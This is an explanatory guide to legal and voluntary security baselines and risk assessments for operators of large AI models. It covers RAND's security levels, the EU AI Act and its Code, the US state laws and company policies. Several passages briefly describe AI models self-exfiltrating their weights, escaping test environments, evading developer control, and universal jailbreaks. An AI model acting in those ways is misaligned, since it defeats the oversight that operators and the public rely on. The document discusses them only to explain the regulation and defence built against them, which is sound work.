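# Minimum Security Standards and Risk Assessments for Operators of Large AI Models

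## What the requirements protect against

The operators of large AI models are the companies that train, hold or run them. Statutes usually call these companies "developers" or "providers". Minimum security standards require operators to prevent unauthorized access to their models and systems. Risk assessments require them to work out, both before and after a model's release, what serious harm it could do and to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Some of these duties are law, while others are companies' public promises or official guidance that a company may follow to show that it obeys the law.

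### What an operator holds

A large AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers create it through a training process rather than writing its rules by hand. The process uses enormous quantities of text, images or code to adjust billions of numbers in the function, called weights, until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (a much shorter description of how the weights connect) and enough computers can run the model.

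Lawmakers mostly gauge the size of a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses large-scale risk once that number passes 10^25. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take twelve days. Training compute is convenient for a statute because an operator can estimate it before training starts, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance on these models made this point in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of that guidance. They noted that the threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed and, on some estimates, will cover hundreds within a few years.

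Most of the security requirements centre on the weights, for reasons set out in a report by RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation. Weights are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model. Estimates that RAND collected put the training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients of a model. They fill terabytes, so an operator has a fair chance of noticing someone copying them out, and few employees need to read them in full, whereas an engineer can memorise the architecture. Theft is also a realistic threat, since RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the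 most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

Training methods are harder to protect than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that no single file contains them. They are spread across source code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal some of them. An operator can keep its weights on a few monitored machines, but to protect its methods it has to limit what each of its researchers knows, which at the higher levels of protection substantially restricts how they ordinarily work. The EU guidance has detailed lists of measures for weights but no comparable list for methods.

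Operators also hold credentials, the passwords and keys that open their systems, which matter chiefly because an intruder with a valid login can get in without breaking anything. RAND's report catalogued 38 routes of attack in nine categories, and Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary, lists the compromise of existing credentials as one of the nine. Operators hold user data as well, including the questions, files and account records that customers leave behind. The AI-specific rules address user data only marginally and leave most of the subject to general data-protection law.

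### Where the requirements came from

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven US companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). They promised to keep unreleased weights in secure environments, limit which employees could reach them and set up programmes to detect insider threats (SiliconANGLE, 2023). That October, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues compared the commitments with established security practice in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023). They found gaps that could be filled by pre-release reviews that depend on the results of a risk assessment, and by monitoring and incident response after release.

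RAND's report followed in the spring of 2024, and the organisation's newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), presented it on 30 May. The report gave companies and officials a common scale of five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. The EU adopted its AI Act the same year. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the Act's requirements for the most advanced models as four duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure digitally and physically. The Act did not specify how to meet these duties, and a Code of Practice filled in the detail on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the mandatory duties. The Code's chapter on safety and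 security refers operators to RAND's report as relevant guidance.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, works mainly through disclosure. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces a finding in which the legislature declares its intent to create more transparency. Large developers must publish and implement a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk, according to the official digest on CalMatters. Incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems, prompted another wave of proposals.

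### Theft, misuse and models that exceed their bounds

An outsider or a dishonest employee may copy the weights, which security specialists call exfiltration, or sabotage the model, for instance by inserting corrupted examples into its training data. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* reports that the head of the US National Security Agency, among others, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Rules differ on how much harm a theft must cause to count as an incident. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's account of SB 53, unauthorised access to weights is a "critical safety incident" when it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that has so far hurt nobody would seem to fall outside that definition. The EU's Code lists exfiltration of weights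 among the security breaches that operators must report, whether or not it causes such harm.

People can misuse a model without breaking in, by using an ordinary account to ask for help with something dangerous. To guard against this, operators train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and reserve some abilities for customers whose identity they have checked. Of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, three concern what people could do with a model's help: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers. Of these three, the cyber risk has materialized most. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testified to a committee of the US Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced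 AI agents for reconnaissance, intrusion and data theft, and that criminals with little skill were developing and selling AI-written ransomware. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association that the large operators support, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the misuse of their products.

Adversarial distillation falls between theft and misuse. A rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival never takes the weights, but, as Meserole explained, its copy acquires the original's abilities without the safeguards. Securing the servers does not prevent this because the rival has access as a customer, so the operator has to detect the pattern of use.

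The remaining danger comes from the model itself. Operators now let models run code, use other software and work for long stretches without supervision, and a model may take steps that nobody authorised. The Code calls the extreme case "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists it fourth among the risks that signatories must assess. Its definition of an insider threat covers AI models as well as disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and includes a model that copies its own weights out of storage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, catastrophic risk under California's law also includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Measures against this danger are called containment. A simple one is the sandbox, a sealed computing environment in which a model can run code without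 reaching the operator's other systems.

The three dangers overlap. Self-exfiltration by a model is a form of theft, and a thief who runs a stolen model can misuse it for as long as they like. The rules therefore address security and risk assessment together.

### Why a security baseline and a risk assessment need each other

A security baseline is the minimum set of protective measures that an operator must have in place. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* uses the term, offering "baseline cyber security principles" for AI systems and the organisations that develop and deploy them. An inspector can check an operator's systems against the baseline on any given day.

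To assess risk under the EU's Code, an operator identifies the serious harms its model could cause, studies each one through model tests and other evidence, and estimates how probable and severe it is. The operator then compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or security measures and repeats the assessment; it may proceed only when the risk is acceptable. Operators choose the limits themselves, which is a weakness, but as CSET observes, having to set them beforehand stops a company from changing how much risk it will accept just before a launch.

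The assessment depends on the baseline because most safeguards work only while the model stays with its operator. Suppose tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The operator adds filters and account checks, tests again, and judges the small remaining danger, called the residual risk, to be acceptable. If someone then steals the weights, they get the model without the filters and account checks, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses. The operator's judgement does not apply to that copy. The Code has operators report how the risk with all protections working compares with the risk from the model when testers draw out its abilities as fully as they can. A larger gap between the two means that safety depends more on keeping the weights secure.

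The baseline depends in turn on the assessment, because security costs money and slows research, and nobody can judge how much a model needs without knowing what it can do. RAND's report sets out which protections should stop which attackers, but deliberately leaves operators and governments to decide how much security a model needs. They must weigh its capabilities, the threat these may pose to national security, and whether comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. Under the Code, an operator must name the attackers it intends to keep out, based on what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. The duty ends if a model is weaker than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain nothing, or once the operator publishes the model's weights. Security measures can no longer limit the harm from such "open" models, and the operator cannot undo publication, so protection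 depends entirely on the assessment it completes beforehand.

A model's weights can be stolen months before the full assessment that precedes a release. The Code therefore asks for lighter tests at set points during development and ties security to expected capabilities as well as proven ones. This makes security depend heavily on the operator's forecast. A company that underestimates its own model will guard it too lightly and release it too freely. The safety margin that operators must build into their decisions is partly meant to absorb such errors, including those from tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do.

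### Naming the measure or naming the result

A prescriptive requirement specifies the measure an operator must take. For example, one item in the Code requires the operator to authorise each person and program allowed to access unreleased weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity), and review the list at least every six months. An inspector can tell from the records whether the operator did this.

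An outcome-based requirement specifies the result and lets the operator choose the means. For example, according to Mayer Brown's (2025) summary of California's law, a developer's published framework must cover the cybersecurity practices it uses to secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute does not prescribe specific measures, so encryption, guards and background checks might all serve.

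Prescriptive rules are easy to check but go out of date quickly, and an operator can satisfy every item and still have a weakness the drafters did not foresee. Rules about outcomes last longer, but someone must judge whether the operator has achieved them. Ee and colleagues wanted developers to start with broad functions and outcomes, and a standards body or industry group to compile a detailed catalogue of measures for achieving them. The US standards agency NIST already had a catalogue of about 1,000 measures for ordinary cybersecurity, but in 2023 nobody had written one for advanced AI.

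The Code combines the two styles by pairing each objective in its security annex with a measure that serves it. For example, it lists sandboxes around a model as a way to reduce the risk that the model exfiltrates itself. An operator may use a different measure that achieves the same objective if it justifies the substitution in the model report it sends to the EU's AI Office for each model. For each listed measure, the operator must show either that it took that measure or that its substitute works.

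## Finding out which rules apply

The criteria that determine which of these requirements bind an operator vary by jurisdiction. The EU and South Korea mainly use training compute, three US states combine training compute with revenue, and China's criterion is whether the public can use the service. The table shows the criteria as of late 2026.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Status | Maximum penalty |
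|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumption); the Commission can designate models below it | None | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
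| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
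| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, with further criteria | None for the safety duties | Identify, assess and mitigate risks; monitor incidents; send results to the ministry | In force since 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services | None; covers services offered to the public | None | Rules on content and training data; security assessment and algorithm filing for influential services | In force since 15 August 2023 | None of its own; other laws supply the fines |

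### The EU's presumption and the status of its Code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to that class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is presumed once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. An operator can argue that its model is an exception, but it must still notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, so an operator that trained its model with 8 x 10^24 FLOP can't assume it is exempt. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of business users.

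An operator must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of expecting that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a trade-press report. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method used to calculate it. If the planned training run is large enough, the two weeks can start before training begins. Operators of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

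The Code of Practice is voluntary, so an operator may show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Signing mainly changes what an operator has to prove. Article 55 lets signatories rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, while an operator that doesn't sign must justify its own method to the Commission. Meta declined to sign but still has the same statutory duties as other operators. The Commission can fine an operator for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code itself, although it must consider commitments made under the Code when setting a fine.

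The Commission also explained how it reads the Act's scope in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July. These do not bind anyone either, but they will guide enforcement, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a notice reposted by SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre. An operator that departs from them risks a court agreeing with the Commission's reading.

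### Three American states with nearly the same text

California, New York and Illinois use almost identical definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train one. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A laboratory with modest sales can therefore be large because of its parent company's revenue, and an independent laboratory whose annual revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026 becomes large on 1 January 2027.

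Under the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clauses in both this statute and the New York text apply only to large frontier developers. A company that raises billions from investors but sells little could train a model above the threshold, skip the transparency report and face no fine under either clause.

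California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment replacing most of it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. She had objected that the original text would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

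The amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and its contacts. Failing to file one costs up to $1,000 a day on top of other penalties.

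Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and the framework and audit from 1 January 2028. Its clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing, gives 2028 for transparency reporting too, but an operator that wants to be safe would publish from 2027. The penalties in the table match those in Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's fact sheet on the law.

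Law firm summaries are a good introduction to these statutes, but they can contain mistakes and don't replace reading the statutes themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) correctly identifies the audit as the largest difference between Illinois and the other two states. But it also presents anonymous internal reporting, monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and quarterly summaries to directors as going beyond California's statute, which already contains all three.

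In each state, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for safety violations. California's law also lets covered employees sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. According to a survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, and federal bills that would impose mandatory duties have not passed.

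### South Korea and China

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP, but a system that reaches this level is covered only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. If an operator skips the risk assessment, the ministry must first order it to correct the violation, and the operator is fined only if it disobeys. The fine is 30 million won, which is trivial for any company that can afford such a model, so the order matters more than the fine.

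China's Interim Measures have no size threshold and apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures refer to the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information for penalties. The personal information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The Measures mostly cover what a service may output and what data it may train on, so an operator can comply with them while doing little of what Article 55 requires.

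### Estimating training compute

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 x active parameters x training tokens

Parameters are, in practice, the weights. When a model processes one token, it uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. The word "active" matters because many recent models are divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Counting all the weights of such a model would overstate its compute several times over.

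Take an invented model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 x (4 x 10^11) x (4 x 10^13) = 9.6 x 10^25 FLOP

This is almost ten times the EU threshold and just under the 10^26 used in the American states and South Korea. The operator might then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If this takes another 10% of the original compute, the total rises to 1.056 x 10^26, which is over every threshold in the table.

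Whether this matters depends on whether the law counts later training. The definitions in California, New York and Illinois expressly add "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to the original run. The EU threshold is also cumulative, and recital 111 of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before deployment. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of drafts by the law firm Orrick, the Commission treats later training by the same operator as part of the same model's life, never as a new model. South Korea's Act refers to cumulative compute without listing the stages, and the most natural reading includes later training. The question doesn't arise in China.

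California and New York also count compute that a developer "intends to use". If the operator in the example planned its reinforcement learning from the start, it became a frontier developer on the first day of training, months before the total passed 10^26.

The example leaves a margin of only 4 x 10^24 FLOP below 10^26, about 4% of the original run, and the formula isn't accurate enough to rely on that. It omits some of the computation used to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Reinforcement learning is harder to count, because the model generates large numbers of trial answers and training may use only some of them. The state laws include reinforcement learning but don't specify whether discarded answers count. An operator can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they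 achieved and the running time. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of it, would need about 278 days for the original run. If either method puts the total near a threshold, it is sensible to assume that the model is over it.

### Models that someone else trained

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model it did not train becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission judges significance case by case and expects few current modifications to reach a third, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

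A company that adapts the invented model would need more than 3.5 x 10^25 FLOP to reach that mark. If the company cannot know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set fixed marks, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists the mark for a model with systemic risk as a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 x 10^24. A modification that took 5 x 10^24 FLOP would pass this fixed mark but fall far short of the relative one, so the company would be better off knowing how much compute the original took.

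A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. Orrick describes the new provider's obligations as limited to the modification, which is true of documentation, the summary of training data and copyright policy, but not of the systemic-risk duties.

When a company builds an unmodified model into a product, the original operator keeps the duties for the model and that company is responsible for the product, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. But if the original operator has clearly excluded the EU market, the duties for the model pass to the company that brings it to that market.

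The American texts are less clear about companies that adapt someone else's model. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company adding a little training to another company's model isn't one. But their definition of a frontier model adds the compute from the original training run to whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and it doesn't require the same company to have done both. The first reading fits the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies, but a cautious company would get legal advice before relying on it.

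### Internal models and published weights

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, and the state laws account for this. Training alone makes a company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the transparency report is triggered by deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation.

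The EU's duties depend on whether a model is placed on the market. Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and the use does not affect people's rights. An operator whose unreleased model writes most of the code for its commercial products would have trouble claiming this exemption, because that work is arguably essential to the products. China's Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

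A model stays in scope when its weights are published. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The three state laws don't exempt open models. They define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights triggers the transparency report requirement.

### Compute, revenue or capability as the trigger

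Ideally, lawmakers would regulate models according to what they can do, but nobody knows this for certain until the model exists, and the operator runs most of the tests. Training compute is known earlier and shows up in hardware records and electricity bills. Revenue is even easier to verify, and using it keeps the heavier duties away from small firms, but it shows how well a company can afford to comply, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is.

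Compute thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model as capable as the invented one would need 2.6 x 10^25 FLOP after two years, which is below the American thresholds, and 6.6 x 10^24 after four, which is below the EU's as well. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, and some models now get much better results by working on a question for longer.

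Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is another way to stay under the threshold. New York's original text covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended law dropped that provision, so a distilled model now counts only if it passes 10^26 itself. This made New York's law consistent with California's but removed the only provision in the three states' laws aimed at cheap copies of dangerous models.

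The laws differ in how quickly they can be changed. The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, without passing a new law, and can designate individual models in the meantime. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour keeping a numerical test. The legislature must vote on any change, and until it changes the definitions, California's law does not cover a model trained with 9 x 10^25 FLOP, however capable it is.

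## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Once an operator knows which rules bind it, the first step in setting its security baseline is to decide how strong an attacker the baseline must stop. Nobody can judge whether the operator's controls are sufficient until it has made this choice. Controls that keep out a hobbyist do little against an intelligence agency. The stronger controls needed to stop an agency would slow the operator down unnecessarily if only hobbyists wanted its model.

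### RAND's scale of attackers and levels

The usual scale for this decision, from RAND's 2024 report, grades attacks by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), which combines the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Each security level (SL1 to SL5) is the protection needed against attacks at the OC level with the same number. The table condenses the full definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

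| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | What the defence should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: a hobbyist, or a hacker attacking targets at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| SL2 | OC2: a professional hacker, or a capable group making a low-priority attempt | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
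| SL3 | OC3: a crime syndicate, terrorist organisation, industrial spy or disgruntled employee | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but far more access | Up to $1 million | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | OC4: a leading state-sponsored group or intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Likely stops most such operations |
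| SL5 | OC5: one of the most capable states pursuing a top priority | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public, several years | Up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

Each category describes a type of operation, and one organisation can mount several types. The top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. An operator therefore has to estimate both what a state could do and how badly that state wants the operator's model.

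The budgets can understate the resources a state brings to an attack. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which might just cover their pay. A state has already paid for its other advantages, such as unreported software flaws and the means to intercept communications, and RAND warns that pricing an attack from scratch overstates the cost to a state. Even a criminal group at OC3 that spent its full $1 million stealing a model like GPT-4 would pay little more than 1% of what the model cost to train.

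The word "likely" also needs careful reading because it has no percentage attached. Even if a defence stops nine in ten OC4 operations, an agency that makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance (1 - 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once.

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND consulted about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 routes of attack would be for each class of attacker. RAND generally put a countermeasure in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so only operators that plan for attacks by states need to defend against them.

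The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates, and an operator that adopts every SL4 measure can't be certain of stopping a state.

The operator has to make different assumptions at each level. SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good practice applied everywhere, and it doesn't cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 the operator assumes that the attacker already has an employee's access or knows of an unreported flaw, so the system needs two independent layers of defence. SL4 calls for four layers, and the operator stops trusting general-purpose hardware at critical points. SL5 calls for eight, and the weights stay on a network with no outside connection,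 except for the copies that serve users. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

### What the EU and California leave to the operator

Under Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025), signatories agree to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the operator expects. As the AI policy organisation ALLAI (2025) points out, the goal determines which security measures are appropriate.

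The Code does not set a minimum SL. A signatory could name only criminals and insiders as its likely attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3, if it had good reason not to expect an attack by a state. The operator of a leading model would struggle to argue this, given the US government's warnings about theft by China. Signatories also recognise in the Code that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, which gives the AI Office an argument against an unambitious goal.

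Commitment 6 exempts a model that is weaker than one anyone can download, so an operator's duty can end when another company publishes a stronger model. The comparison is easy if the published model is better at everything, but harder if the operator's model is weaker overall and better at, say, virology. That operator would be unwise to claim the exemption, because a thief would gain a capability that no downloadable model has.

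California's law lets the operator decide how capable an attacker to plan for, so a framework aimed at SL2 and one aimed at SL4 could both satisfy it. Because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, a precise and ambitious target increases its legal exposure, while a vague one adds little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company addresses California's requirements in a separate document, so its voluntary targets and legal commitments need not match.

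### The targets operators have set

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. "Security level 2+" applies to models that could cause additional severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. It means SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. This raised the company's standard for misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. Level 3 applies once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

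Google DeepMind reasons that the groups a model would help most with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be capable of theft at OC3. This assumes that whoever steals the weights will also be the one using them. But a crime syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and a much weaker group could then run the model. For cyberattacks, the company accepts that well-resourced states might want the weights, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the harm. It concludes that higher security would probably hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile.

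These levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind can proceed without reaching them. It may judge its existing security adequate because that security matches what others apply to similar models, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard covers attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can devise new attacks from unreported flaws. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Later that month, it applied ASL-3 to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution,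 saying it could not rule out that the model needed the standard.

Anthropic defends excluding these insiders by arguing that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thinks this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than from theft of the weights by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument is reasonable for an employee who keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but less convincing for one who posts them online, where anyone can download them. The exclusion also seems to put ASL-3 below SL3, since OC3 includes insiders as well placed as a senior researcher.

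The current policy, version 3.4 of 8 July 2026, keeps the ASL-3 protections or better for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises at least the same protections for models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel weapons. It believes that these models, and models that automate AI research, probably need security close to SL4, but it recommends that level for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. It commits to delaying development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has or will soon have a model that automates AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If competitors are close and all of them have strong protections, it commits to matching those protections.

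OpenAI organised its Preparedness Framework around capability thresholds and did not adopt RAND's levels. The April 2025 version required a list of security controls, including threat modelling, access management and independent audits, for any model that reached its "High" threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified stronger controls. The list does not show how strong an attacker OpenAI expected the controls to stop.

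### Whether to stop at SL3

The practical case for SL3 is that an ordinary company can reach it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about protecting training methods, judged that their third level probably fits within recognisable corporate structures, while the fourth and fifth would reshape how a company operates. Those higher levels include shielded facilities, personnel vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel. Protecting weights disrupts daily work less, but RAND also found that SL4 reduces productivity significantly more than the levels below it. Some of its experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered this limit unnecessary or unworkable.

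Competition weakens a company's incentive to adopt stronger security. If one company pays for SL4 and a rival with an equally capable model stays at SL2, a state can steal the rival's model instead. Google DeepMind makes this point about its recommended levels, and Anthropic describes some safeguards as difficult for one company to achieve alone. The argument is sound, but every company can use it to justify waiting for the others, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic both benefit from making it. It is a better reason to set a common requirement than to choose any particular level.

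The first reason to aim for SL4 or SL5 is the resources that states have. RAND cites reports that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, enough for 40 to 80 operations at the OC4 budget. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a defector's 2015 account. RAND also cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate American critical infrastructure. No theft by a state has been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

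Weaker attackers may also become more capable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the work on RAND's scale, argues that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, and he proposes a national effort to reach SL5. If he is right, a criminal group with an OC3 budget could gain some of the abilities of OC4, and a defence designed against the criminals of 2024 would no longer stop it.

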